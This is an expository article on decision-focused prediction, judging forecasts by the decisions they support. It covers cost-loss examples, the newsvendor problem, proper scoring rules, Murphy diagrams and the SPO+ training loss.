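# Decision-focused prediction: forecasts and uncertainty estimates judged by the decisions they support

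## How a forecast becomes a decision

Decision-focused prediction means judging a forecast by how well people fare when they act on it, whereas ordinary forecast evaluation compares the forecast with what happened. The subject draws on meteorology, statistics, machine learning and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics). It starts from the observation that the more accurate of two forecasts can lead to the worse choice. Meteorologists noticed this early. At a panel discussion in 1951, the statistician Glenn Brier warned that the forecast with the best score "may not be the most useful forecast", a remark that Brown, Takacs and colleagues recall in *Summary of Workshop on Forecast Verification* (2002).

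### Outcomes, actions and losses

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) sets out the standard parts of a decision under uncertainty. The state of the world, s, is uncertain, such as whether there will be frost tonight or whether demand will be high or low next week. The decision maker sees some evidence about s, picks an action a from those available, and receives a utility u(s, a), a number for how good that action turns out to be in that state. A forecast based on the evidence informs the choice of action. In its fullest form, the forecast gives a probability for every possible state. A point forecast is a single number, such as a demand of 100 units.

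Someone who takes the forecast as true will choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u(s, a) over the states, weighted by their forecast probabilities. This action is called the best response to the forecast, or the Bayes act in statistics. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses losses instead of utilities, so the Bayes act is the action with the lowest expected loss. Simeone shows that a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average result, needs nothing from the evidence beyond the correct probabilities given that evidence.

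Once the outcome is known, a forecast can be judged by its decision loss, or regret, which is the cost of the action it led to minus the cost of the action the decision maker would have taken knowing the outcome. The loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever those two actions are the same, no matter how wrong the forecast was in other respects. Even a forecaster with the correct probabilities can't always bring it to zero, because someone acting on those probabilities will sometimes guard against a frost that never comes.

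### Protecting against a loss

The simplest worked case is the cost-loss model, a staple of weather economics. Suppose a grower can cover a crop against frost for 10 and would lose 100 if frost hit the crop uncovered. If p is the probability of frost, covering always costs 10 and not covering costs 100p on average, so covering is cheaper on average when p exceeds 0.1. This threshold, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, is called the cost-loss ratio. The decision loss is 10 if the grower covers the crop on a mild night and 90 if the grower leaves it uncovered on a frosty one, because even with perfect foresight the grower would have spent 10 on the cover that frosty night.

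The grower only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.1. A revision from 0.09 to 0.11 leads the grower to put the cover on. A revision from 0.5 to 0.8 is fifteen times as large but doesn't affect the decision, because the grower would use the cover at either probability.

Small errors near the threshold cost little. If the true probability is 0.11 and the forecast is 0.09, the grower leaves the crop uncovered at an average cost of 11, when covering it would have cost 10. Errors become costly when the forecast is on one side of the threshold and the true probability is far on the other side. If the true probability is 0.2, a forecast of 0.08 is much closer than a forecast of 0.6, but it leads the grower to leave the crop uncovered at an average cost of 20, whereas a grower who relied on the 0.6 forecast would pay 10 for the cover.

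Which errors matter also depends on the user. A builder who must pay 60 to avoid a loss of 100 has a cost-loss ratio of 0.6, so the revision from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the builder's decision and the one from 0.09 to 0.11 does not. No single figure can therefore give the value of a forecasting system. *Forecast verification*, the reference site of the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), describes a measure called relative value, which meteorologists plot as a curve across cost-loss ratios. It equals 1 when the forecasts are perfect and 0 when the user does no better with them than by acting on the event's long-run frequency. It can also be negative, which means the user would save money by ignoring the forecasts.

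### Ordering stock

The newsvendor problem has the same logic, but with many possible actions instead of two. A shop must decide how much to stock before it knows the demand, and unsold units become worthless. Each unit costs 2 to order, and each unit of unmet demand costs 10 in lost sales.

Adding one more unit to an order costs 2 for certain and saves 10 if demand exceeds the order. The shop should therefore keep adding units until the probability of running short falls to 2/10, or 0.2. The right order is the 0.8 quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below with probability 0.8. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, Liu (2026) derives the general rule that, with ordering cost c and lost-sale cost p, the best order is the (p − c)/p quantile.

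If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the 0.8 quantile is about 117, but the most accurate point forecast is 100 under both squared and absolute error. A shop that orders the forecast amount of 100 has an average cost of about 280, counting purchases and lost sales. Ordering 117 lowers the average cost to about 256. With perfect foresight it would be 200, so the expected decision loss is about 80 when the shop orders 100 and about 56 when it orders 117.

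The gap between the two numbers depends on the spread of demand and the cost of a lost sale, neither of which is captured by the mean. With a standard deviation of 40, the order rises to about 134, although the point forecast is unchanged. If a lost sale costs only 2.50, the right order is the 0.2 quantile, which is about 83 with the original standard deviation.

### When one number is enough

A point forecast does suffice when the uncertain quantities enter the cost linearly. Take a driver who wants the route with the shortest expected travel time. The time for a route is the sum of the times on its roads, so its average is the sum of their averages, and the driver can compare routes using the mean for each road without knowing anything about the spread. In Liu's notation c is the vector of unknown costs and w the plan, and the cost to be minimised is the product cᵀw. Its expected value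 is E[c]ᵀw, in which only the mean of c appears. The decision loss of a prediction ĉ is then

cᵀw\*(ĉ) − cᵀw\*(c),

where w\*(ĉ) is the cheapest plan if the prediction is right and w\*(c) the cheapest plan under the true costs.

Outside the linear case, the average cost generally differs from the cost at the average, so the mean can mislead. Sometimes another single number is enough, as the 0.8 quantile is for the shop. An investor who weighs expected return against risk needs the spread of returns as well as their mean. When constraints are uncertain, a plan that is feasible under average conditions may be impossible under many of the conditions that arise. Liu reports counterexamples with several products in which no point forecast reproduces the best decision. In such cases the planner needs the whole distribution, or at least much more information about it than one number.

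Even when one number is enough, the forecaster has to know which number to report. Squared error rewards reporting the mean, and absolute error rewards reporting the median. To show how serious the problem is when nobody specifies which number to report, Gneiting simulates a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and always reports the true mean for the day. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 forecasts, where lower is better.

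| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist, who has no skill at all, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error (the error as a share of the forecast). With the same knowledge, the statistician can lower her absolute error to 0.86 by reporting the median, if she is told in advance that absolute error will count. Gneiting concludes that whoever orders a point forecast must either disclose the scoring function beforehand or ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and score it accordingly. The shop's costs are such a scoring function. Each unit too many wastes 2, and each unit too few forgoes 8 (the 10 lost, less the 2 the unit would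 have cost), so a forecaster who faces those penalties does best to report the 0.8 quantile.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster who serves many users cannot report a separate quantile to each of them, and will often issue probabilities instead. Users most often ask that these probabilities be calibrated, which weather forecasters call reliable. This means that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, frost should occur on three in ten of the nights when its forecast probability is 0.3.

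Simeone shows that, for a user who has only a calibrated forecast, choosing the action with the highest expected utility under that forecast is the best available policy on average. The expected utility the user calculates from the forecast also equals the utility they will get on average. For example, a grower who expects to lose 5 per uncovered night will lose about that much per uncovered night, averaged over a season.

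A calibrated forecast can still fail to distinguish nights when frost is more likely from nights when it is less likely. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights, and a forecaster says 0.3 every night regardless of conditions. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and the grower covers the crop every night at a cost of 10. A better-informed forecaster, also calibrated, says 0.05 on half the nights and 0.55 on the other half. The grower can now leave the crop uncovered on the nights at 0.05, at an average loss of 5, and the average cost per night falls to 7.5. The second forecaster's advantage is resolution, the ability to sort nights into groups that differ in how often frost occurs.

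Statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasters on both properties at once. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. In the notation of *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for announcing the distribution P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P is Q.

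The best-known example is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 and announces p expects a penalty of (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is smallest at p = 0.3. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between p and y, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and the same forecaster would do best to announce 0.

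The Brier score improves with both calibration and resolution. JWGFVR gives the standard breakdown of the score as a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for resolution, plus a term for how variable the event is. In the frost example, the unvarying forecaster scores 0.21 and the better-informed colleague about 0.15. This improvement was worth 2.5 a night to the grower. The builder whose threshold for protecting is 0.6 gains nothing from it, because none of the forecasts (0.05, 0.3 or 0.55) reaches that threshold.

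In the long run, a forecaster who knows and reports the true probabilities gets the best score under any proper scoring rule. Real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of them in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. They advise choosing the rule to suit the application. A proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't determine whose errors do more harm.

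### Fitting a model and then optimising

When the forecaster is a statistical model, the same difficulty arises in training. The usual two-stage method fits the model for predictive accuracy, then optimises the decision as if the predictions were right. A sound reason for using this method is that, for the linear problems described above, Liu shows that the decision loss is at most the prediction error multiplied by the greatest distance between two feasible plans. If the prediction error falls to zero, the decision loss does too.

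Many wrong predictions still lead to the right plan. In practice, some error nearly always remains, particularly when the model is misspecified, meaning that the family of models being considered does not contain the process that generated the data. The standard example is a straight line fitted to a curved trend. The line must be wrong somewhere, and the criterion used to fit it determines where its errors fall.

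Liu illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other varies with a feature x, such as the weather. The true costs cross at about x = 1. A least-squares fit follows the data well overall but puts the crossing at about x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between those values. Another fit is much less accurate overall but puts the crossing in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions. Accuracy far from the crossing improves the fit but doesn't help the driver choose the better route.

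### Consistency, quality and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers gain from using the forecasts. A proper scoring rule measures quality in a way that encourages consistency, while decision loss measures value.

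JWGFVR gives examples of how a forecast's quality and value can differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is of high quality but helps almost nobody. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong spots does poorly on most standard measures, though it may be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. The site also suggests that deliberately overforecasting fog at airports may be justified, because a missed fog is so expensive. This is more doubtful, because it sacrifices consistency for one kind of user. The airport could get the same protection by setting its own low threshold for acting on the forecaster's true probability, and the inflated forecast would mislead anyone for whom precautions are expensive.

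Murphy added that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value need not rise with quality unless one accounts for the several aspects of quality. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for conventional and AI weather models, still uses his division three decades later and tests for consistency and quality. It notes that people often neglect value because they assume it follows from quality.

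Researchers have reached five conclusions about what forecasters should aim for. The oldest is that they should supply accurate probabilities and leave each user to weigh the consequences. Advocates of decision-focused learning would instead train the model to minimize the loss from the decisions it leads to. More recent work seeks a single forecast that carries guarantees for many decision makers at once, even if it doesn't fully match the true probabilities. Some researchers argue for prediction sets when users must above all avoid bad outcomes. A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Others would choose questions to forecast by whether the answers could change what somebody does.

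## The case for accurate probabilities that serve every user

The oldest of the five positions keeps forecasting separate from deciding. Its main argument concerns the true conditional distribution, which gives each outcome its correct probability given the evidence. Whatever their utility function, people who act on that distribution do at least as well on average as they would by acting on any other forecast drawn from the same evidence.

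The best response to the true distribution is the action a that maximizes expected utility, Σ π(s | x) u(s, a), where π(s | x) is the true probability of state s given evidence x. Any other forecast leads the user to choose from the same actions, and none of them has a higher expected utility. Since this holds for any utility function u, the same probabilities serve a grower, a builder and an insurer, even when prices change.

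*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) reports two theorems that extend the point to forecasters with different information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) showed that if two forecasters both issue the correct distribution given what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed one's forecasts are at least as good for any decision. Tsyplakov added that a forecaster who issues the correct distribution given their information does at least as well as anyone using the same information or only part of it, by any method.

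The argument assumes that the event is independent of both the forecast and the action. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, states both conditions. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but publishing a forecast of a bank run might help cause one.

### What happens when a forecaster favours one user

Suppose the risk of frost is 0.05 on 40 days, 0.15 on another 40, 0.5 on ten and 0.9 on another ten, so frost should come on about 22 of the 100 days. A grower and a builder each lose 100 on a frosty day without protection. The grower's covers now cost 12 a day, and the builder's protection costs 60.

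If the grower and the builder both know the true risks, the grower uses the covers on the 60 days when the risk is 0.15 or more. Using them costs 720, and the expected frost damage on the other 40 days is 200, for a total of 920. The builder protects only on the ten days when the risk is 0.9. That costs 600, and the expected loss on the other 90 days is 1,300, for a total of 1,900.

Suppose that the forecaster works for the grower and announces 0.9 on all 60 days when the grower ought to use the covers. The grower still pays 920. A builder who trusts these forecasts buys protection on 60 days for 3,600 and loses 200 on the rest. The total of 3,800 is twice what the builder would have paid knowing the true risks, and much more than the 2,200 that the builder would expect to lose by never protecting. The grower would pay the same total if the price of covers rose to 60 and the forecaster kept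 issuing the same forecasts.

A forecaster could in principle prepare a separate forecast for each user and revise it whenever that user's costs changed. Ehm and colleagues point out that this is often impractical, because national and international weather centres serve a great many communities and users' costs may be unknown or confidential.

### Auditing the forecaster

Honest probabilities are also easier to check. Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can see whether frost came on about 15% of the days with a forecast of 0.15, without knowing how people used the forecasts. The forecasts that favour the grower fail this check, because frost comes on only about 20 of the 60 days with a forecast of 0.9. If the forecaster said the numbers were meant to suit the grower, an auditor would need to know the grower's costs to tell deliberate exaggeration from bad forecasting.

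Auditors usually draw a reliability diagram, which plots how often the event happened against the probability the forecaster gave. The traditional method sorts forecasts into bins, and the diagram can change considerably with the choice of bins. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend a method that removes this choice by fitting a curve on which the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. They applied it to four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017, and found that the forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Korean Space Weather Agency were well calibrated, while those from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin were not.

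A reliability diagram does not measure resolution, so an auditor also needs a proper scoring rule. For yes-or-no events, such a rule has an exact interpretation in terms of decisions.

### A proper score as an average of decision losses

Consider a user who can pay c to avoid a loss of 1, so that c is also the cost-loss ratio. With the forecast p and the outcome y written as in the Brier score, the user's decision loss, S_c(p, y), is

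- c if p > c and y = 0, because the protection was unnecessary;
- 1 − c if p ≤ c and y = 1, because the user lost 1 when protection would have cost c;
- 0 in all other cases.

Subject to technical conditions that rarely matter in practice, every proper scoring rule S for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these losses over all cost-loss ratios:

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_c(p, y) w(c) dc.

The nonnegative function w(c) is the weight on users whose ratio is c. Conversely, any such weighting produces a proper score. Mark Schervish proved the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Shuford and colleagues studied an earlier version in 1966, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009).

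The Brier score corresponds to a constant weight of 2. If the event does not happen, the users who lose are those with ratios below p, who bought protection they didn't need. Their weighted losses add up to

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

If the event happens, the users who lose are those with ratios of p or above, who went without protection. Their losses add up to

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)².

The Brier score is twice the average decision loss of a population whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and who all have the same amount at risk. A forecast of 0.3 on a day without frost scores 0.09, so the average member of this population loses 0.045 of that amount.

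It is less obvious that every proper score must have this form. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. Let S′(t, y) be the rate at which the penalty changes as the forecast passes t. When the true probability is t, a forecaster facing a proper score has the lowest expected penalty at a forecast of t, so the expected rate of change there is zero:

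t S′(t, 1) + (1 − t) S′(t, 0) = 0.

So S′(t, 0)/t equals −S′(t, 1)/(1 − t). If w(t) is this common value, then S′(t, 0) = t w(t), and integrating from 0 to p gives the weighted losses of everyone who bought unnecessary protection. Integrating S′(t, 1) similarly gives the weighted losses of those who went without protection.

Leonard Savage had found an equivalent description in 1971. Take any convex curve φ and draw its tangent at the forecast p. The penalty is the height of the curve above that tangent at the outcome y:

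S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p).

With φ(t) = t², this is the Brier score, (y − p)². The curvature of φ links the two descriptions, because φ″(c) equals the weight w(c). If φ bends sharply near 0.1 and is nearly straight elsewhere, the score depends mainly on users with ratios near 0.1.

Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why someone who cares only about practical results should want accurate probabilities. A person who thinks there is a 0.3 chance of rain may not yet know whether they will use this belief to decide about an umbrella, a walk or a bet. Any choice between two actions can be described by a threshold and a stake. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day adds a loss of 2, and being without one on a wet day adds a loss of 3, so the threshold is 2/5 and the stake is 5. Averaging the expected loss over all the decisions that might come up gives a proper score, in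 which w(c) is the chance of facing a decision with threshold c multiplied by the expected stake. The score is strictly proper if the person cannot rule out any range of thresholds.

A public forecaster can reason in the same way about a population of users. The weight w(c) then reflects how many of them have the ratio c and how much they stand to lose. This is a practical reason to score forecasters with a strictly proper rule when their users are unknown, but it doesn't settle which rule to use. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that the weights behind the common scores poorly match real decisions.

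### Two calibrated forecasters, two kinds of user

The choice of weights matters because real forecasters don't know the true risks. Suppose two of them, P and Q, forecast frost for the same 100 days.

| Days | True risk | P's forecast | Q's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

P and Q are both calibrated. P forecasts a 0.7 chance of frost on 20 days, and frost should come on 14 of them. Q forecasts a 0.1 chance on 80 days, and frost should come on eight. P distinguishes only between the two groups of low-risk days, and Q only between the high-risk groups.

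When a calibrated forecaster gives a day probability p, the expected Brier penalty for that day is p(1 − p). The average over the 100 days is 0.112 for P and 0.106 for Q, so Q scores better.

The grower should nevertheless choose P. When covers cost 12, the grower's threshold is 0.12, and P's forecasts lead to the same actions as the true risks, for a total expected cost of 920. With Q's forecast of 0.10, the grower leaves the crop uncovered on all 80 low-risk days and has an expected loss of 800. Covers on the other 20 days cost 240, which brings the total to 1,040.

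The builder, whose threshold is 0.6, should choose Q. If the builder relies on P, it buys protection on all 20 high-risk days for 1,200 and loses 800 on the other days, for a total of 2,000. Q's forecasts match the true risks on the high-risk days, and the builder pays a total of 1,900 when using them.

The next table gives the expected total at five prices of protection, with the loss still at 100.

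| Cost of protection | Relying on P | Relying on Q | Knowing the true risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 12 | 920 | 1,040 | 920 |
| 30 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 95 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

P is better for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.05 and 0.15, and its largest saving is 200, at a ratio of 0.10. Q is better between 0.5 and 0.9, and its largest saving is also 200, at a ratio of 0.7. At all other ratios the two forecasters lead to the same total. Plotted against the ratio, the savings form two triangles of equal height, but Q's is four times as wide, which is the whole reason Q has the better Brier score. Per day and per unit of loss, the areas of the triangles are 0.001 for P and 0.004 for Q, and twice the difference is 0.006, the gap between the Brier scores of 0.112 and 0.106. P would rank first under another proper score that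 put more than four times as much weight on each ratio in P's range as on each ratio in Q's.

A ranking therefore holds for all users only when one forecaster does at least as well as the other at every cost-loss ratio. Statisticians say that such a forecaster dominates the other. It also does at least as well on every proper score, since a proper score averages performance across these ratios with non-negative weights.

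DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, approach the same idea by comparing calibrated forecasters. They call A at least as refined as B if someone could merge or randomise A's forecasts, using no other information, to produce forecasts equivalent to B's. Someone who knows the true risks could imitate Q by saying 0.10 on every low-risk day. But nobody could produce Q's forecasts from P's alone, or P's from Q's alone.

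They also report a test that needs only how often each forecaster uses each probability. Let F(t) be the share of forecasts at or below t. A is at least as refined as B exactly when, for every c, the area under F from 0 to c is at least as large for A as for B. At c = 0.10 the area is 0.02 for P and 0 for Q, while at c = 0.7 it is 0.48 for P and 0.50 for Q, so neither is as refined as the other. This agrees with the comparison of costs, because the average expense per unit of loss for a user who relies on a calibrated forecaster is c minus that area.

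Someone who saw both forecasts every day could work out the true risk by using P to separate the low-risk days and Q to separate the high-risk ones. Averaging the forecasts would be a mistake, because it gives 0.075 on days when the risk is 0.05. DeGroot and Fienberg warn more generally that the average of two calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated.

### Plotting loss against the cost-loss ratio

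Ehm and colleagues propose checking for dominance with a plot they call a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who used similar plots for weather forecasts in the 1970s. The horizontal axis is the cost-loss ratio, and the vertical axis is the average decision loss of users with that ratio. Each forecaster has one curve, and lower is better. The area under a curve is half the Brier score. If one curve is never above another, its forecaster dominates the other. If the curves cross, different users should prefer different forecasters.

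An analyst can check for dominance exactly and quickly in a finite record of forecasts. The difference between two curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so the analyst only has to compare the curves at each probability that either forecaster issued, and just below it. Dominance in a limited record may still be partly luck, so Ehm and colleagues add confidence bands to plots of the difference.

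One example covers 186 quarters and compares US recession probabilities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, with those from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For forecasts of the current quarter, the survey had the lower loss at every ratio, partly because its panellists see news from within the quarter that the model lacks. The confidence bands for the difference in loss excluded zero at low ratios, so the evidence is strongest for users who would act on even a small chance of recession.

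Dimitriadis and colleagues found that NOAA's solar flare forecasts dominated the Korean agency's, so every user would have done at least as well with NOAA's. The curves for the Korean agency and Trinity College Dublin crossed, with Trinity's forecasts giving lower losses at ratios up to about 0.30 and the Korean ones giving lower losses above 0.50. The Brier score favoured the Korean agency, with 0.184 against Trinity's 0.193. The logarithmic score, which puts much more weight on ratios near 0 and 1, favoured Trinity because the Korean agency had given probability zero to an outcome that then occurred, which incurs an infinite penalty.

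Crossings may be common. Ehm and colleagues also examined ten artificial forecasters, built to resemble members of the public forecasting 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. With so few events, this is weak evidence about real forecasters, but it suggests that ranking forecasters by a single score will often mislead some users about which one to choose.

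A crossing matters only if it falls within the range of users' ratios. If everyone who consulted P and Q had a ratio below 0.5, P would be at least as good for all of them despite its worse Brier score. For this reason, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes scores that average the loss over a plausible range of ratios. These scores require some knowledge of the users, but much less than a forecast made for one of them.

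The single curve works for yes-or-no events. Ehm and colleagues derive similar plots for forecasts of a mean or a quantile, but conclude that there is probably no comparably simple set of elementary decisions for probabilities of three or more outcomes. The true distribution is optimal for any number of outcomes, and this result does not depend on the plots.

Forecasters who fall short of the true distribution can still improve without harming any user. Ehm and colleagues show that moving a forecast towards the true probability, without overshooting it, never raises the expected loss at any cost-loss ratio. If Q forecast 0.08 on the days at 0.05 and 0.12 on the days at 0.15, some users would gain and none would lose. But sometimes a forecaster can reduce the error on some days only by increasing it on others, as when fitting a straight line to a curved trend. The forecaster must then choose,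 knowingly or not, which users bear the error.

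## The case for training the forecast on the decision

Advocates of decision-focused learning accept that a perfect forecast would serve every user best, but every practical model makes errors. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) argue in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* that the task should determine where those errors occur. For example, a self-driving car's vision system will sometimes misclassify objects. Mistaking a pedestrian for a tree lowers its accuracy as much as mistaking a rubbish bin for a tree, but is far more dangerous.

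Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) point out in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* that ordinary training also distributes errors, but without regard to the decision. The least-squares fit that misplaced the crossing between two routes is an example. This hardly matters with the right family of models and enough data, so the argument applies mainly to misspecified models.

Decision-focused learning changes how the model is trained. The model still produces a forecast, and an optimiser turns it into a plan. During training, the modeller runs the optimiser on the model's current predictions, measures how well the resulting plan would have performed under the conditions that actually occurred, and adjusts the model to improve that performance.

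One could go further and train a network to produce plans directly, without a forecast. Donti and colleagues tried this for scheduling power generation, and the network failed to learn the limits on how fast output can change from one hour to the next. An optimiser enforces such limits automatically. In a stock-ordering problem, they also found that training through a forecast needed less data than training without one.

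### Cones of equivalent predictions

In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) proposed training on the decision loss for linear problems, cᵀw\*(ĉ) − cᵀw\*(c), which they call the SPO loss.

Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which always costs 1, or a back road, which will cost 0.9 today. If a model predicts 1.1 for the back road, an error of 0.2, the driver takes the motorway and the decision loss is 0.1. If the model predicts 0.1, its error is 0.8, four times as large, but the driver takes the back road and the decision loss is zero.

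Each possible pair of costs is a point in a plane, with the motorway's cost on one axis and the back road's on the other. The diagonal where the two costs are equal divides the plane in half. The driver takes the motorway for any prediction on the side where its cost is lower, and the back road for any prediction on the other side.

Liu describes the general case. When the constraints are linear, the feasible plans form a polyhedron, and at least one of its corners is always optimal. The cost vectors for which a given corner is cheapest form a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is cheapest. A four-sided figure, for example, has four cones, one for each corner.

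All predictions in the same cone lead to the same plan, so the decision loss is constant inside each cone. At a boundary it can jump by the true difference in cost between the two plans. Liu compares the problem to classification, in which the model has to assign each case to the right corner and some mistakes are worse than others. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that, with two options and equally bad mistakes, the decision loss counts misclassifications. Minimising that count is already NP-hard in many cases, so no efficient general method is known.

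When several routes tie for the lowest predicted cost, the loss is calculated as if the driver takes the one with the highest actual cost. If it were calculated using the best of the tied routes, a model could get a perfect score by predicting a cost of zero for every road, which makes all routes tie and doesn't help the driver choose.

The flatness is a greater obstacle. Programmers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then move all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Inside a cone, a slight change in the prediction does not change the plan or its cost, so the gradient is zero. A model that predicts 1.1 for the back road sends the driver the wrong way, but a prediction of 1.09 would do no better, so the gradient does not show that the prediction should fall below 1.

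### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the decision loss during training with a surrogate that has a useful slope. To derive it, take the decision loss and both add and subtract twice the predicted cost of the chosen plan:

(c − 2ĉ)ᵀw\*(ĉ) + 2ĉᵀw\*(ĉ) − cᵀw\*(c).

Next, replace the first term with its largest value over all the feasible plans, S. In the second term, replace w\*(ĉ) with w\*(c). This can't lower the total, because w\*(ĉ) is by definition the cheapest plan under the prediction ĉ. The result is the SPO+ loss:

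ℓ(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw\*(c) − cᵀw\*(c).

The SPO+ loss is never smaller than the decision loss. It is also convex in the prediction, so when a linear model is trained on it, every local minimum is a global minimum.

For the driver, c is (1, 0.9), so the best plan is the back road, which costs 0.9. If the model predicts a cost of 1.1 for the back road, c − 2ĉ is (−1, −1.3), and the larger entry is −1. Adding twice the back road's predicted cost and subtracting its true cost gives an SPO+ loss of −1 + 2.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. If the model predicts 0.1, c − 2ĉ is (−1, 0.7), and the loss is 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0. In general, a prediction of p gives a loss of 2p − 1.9, or zero if that is negative.

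| Predicted cost of the back road | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The SPO+ loss starts to rise at 0.95, halfway between the true cost and the threshold, so training on it leaves a safety margin. It keeps rising past the threshold, even though a driver whose model predicts 1.5 is no worse off than one whose model predicts 1.1. When there are two options and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, it becomes the hinge loss, which is the basis of the support vector machine, a standard classification method.

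The slope at a prediction ĉ is 2(w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c)). When the prediction is 1.1, 2ĉ − c is (1, 1.3), and the motorway is the cheapest plan under those costs. The slope is then 2 for the back road's predicted cost and −2 for the motorway's, so gradient descent lowers the back road's predicted cost and raises the motorway's. The modeller can compute w\*(c) for every training case in advance, but has to solve for w\*(2ĉ − c) again whenever the prediction changes.

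Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, given full knowledge of the distribution, minimising the SPO+ loss also minimises the decision loss if the costs are continuously distributed and symmetric about their mean. The slope formula shows why symmetry helps. If the prediction is the mean μ, then 2μ − c is the reflection of c through the mean, so under symmetry it has the same distribution as c. The two plans in the formula are then equal on average, so the average slope is zero and the mean minimises the SPO+ loss. In a linear problem, the mean also leads to the best plan. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) added bounds on how much decision loss can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

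Symmetry is a restrictive assumption, because travel times are often skewed. Suppose the back road costs 0.5 on four days out of five and 4 on the fifth, when there is a jam, and the driver can't tell in advance which day it is. The back road's average cost is 1.2, so the driver should take the motorway. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest, at 0.7, when the model predicts 0.75 for the back road, which leads the driver to take it. Predicting the correct mean of 1.2 gives a higher average SPO+ loss of 1.24. A least-squares fit would predict 1.2, and the driver would take the motorway.

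### Differentiating through the optimiser

Donti and colleagues get their gradient from the optimiser. When costs curve smoothly, the best plan shifts gradually as the forecast changes. The best plan satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that link it to the forecast and the constraints. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution is the rate at which the plan changes with the forecast. To find how to adjust each of the model's parameters, the modeller multiplies this rate by the rate at which the cost changes with the plan and the rate at which the forecast changes with the parameter.

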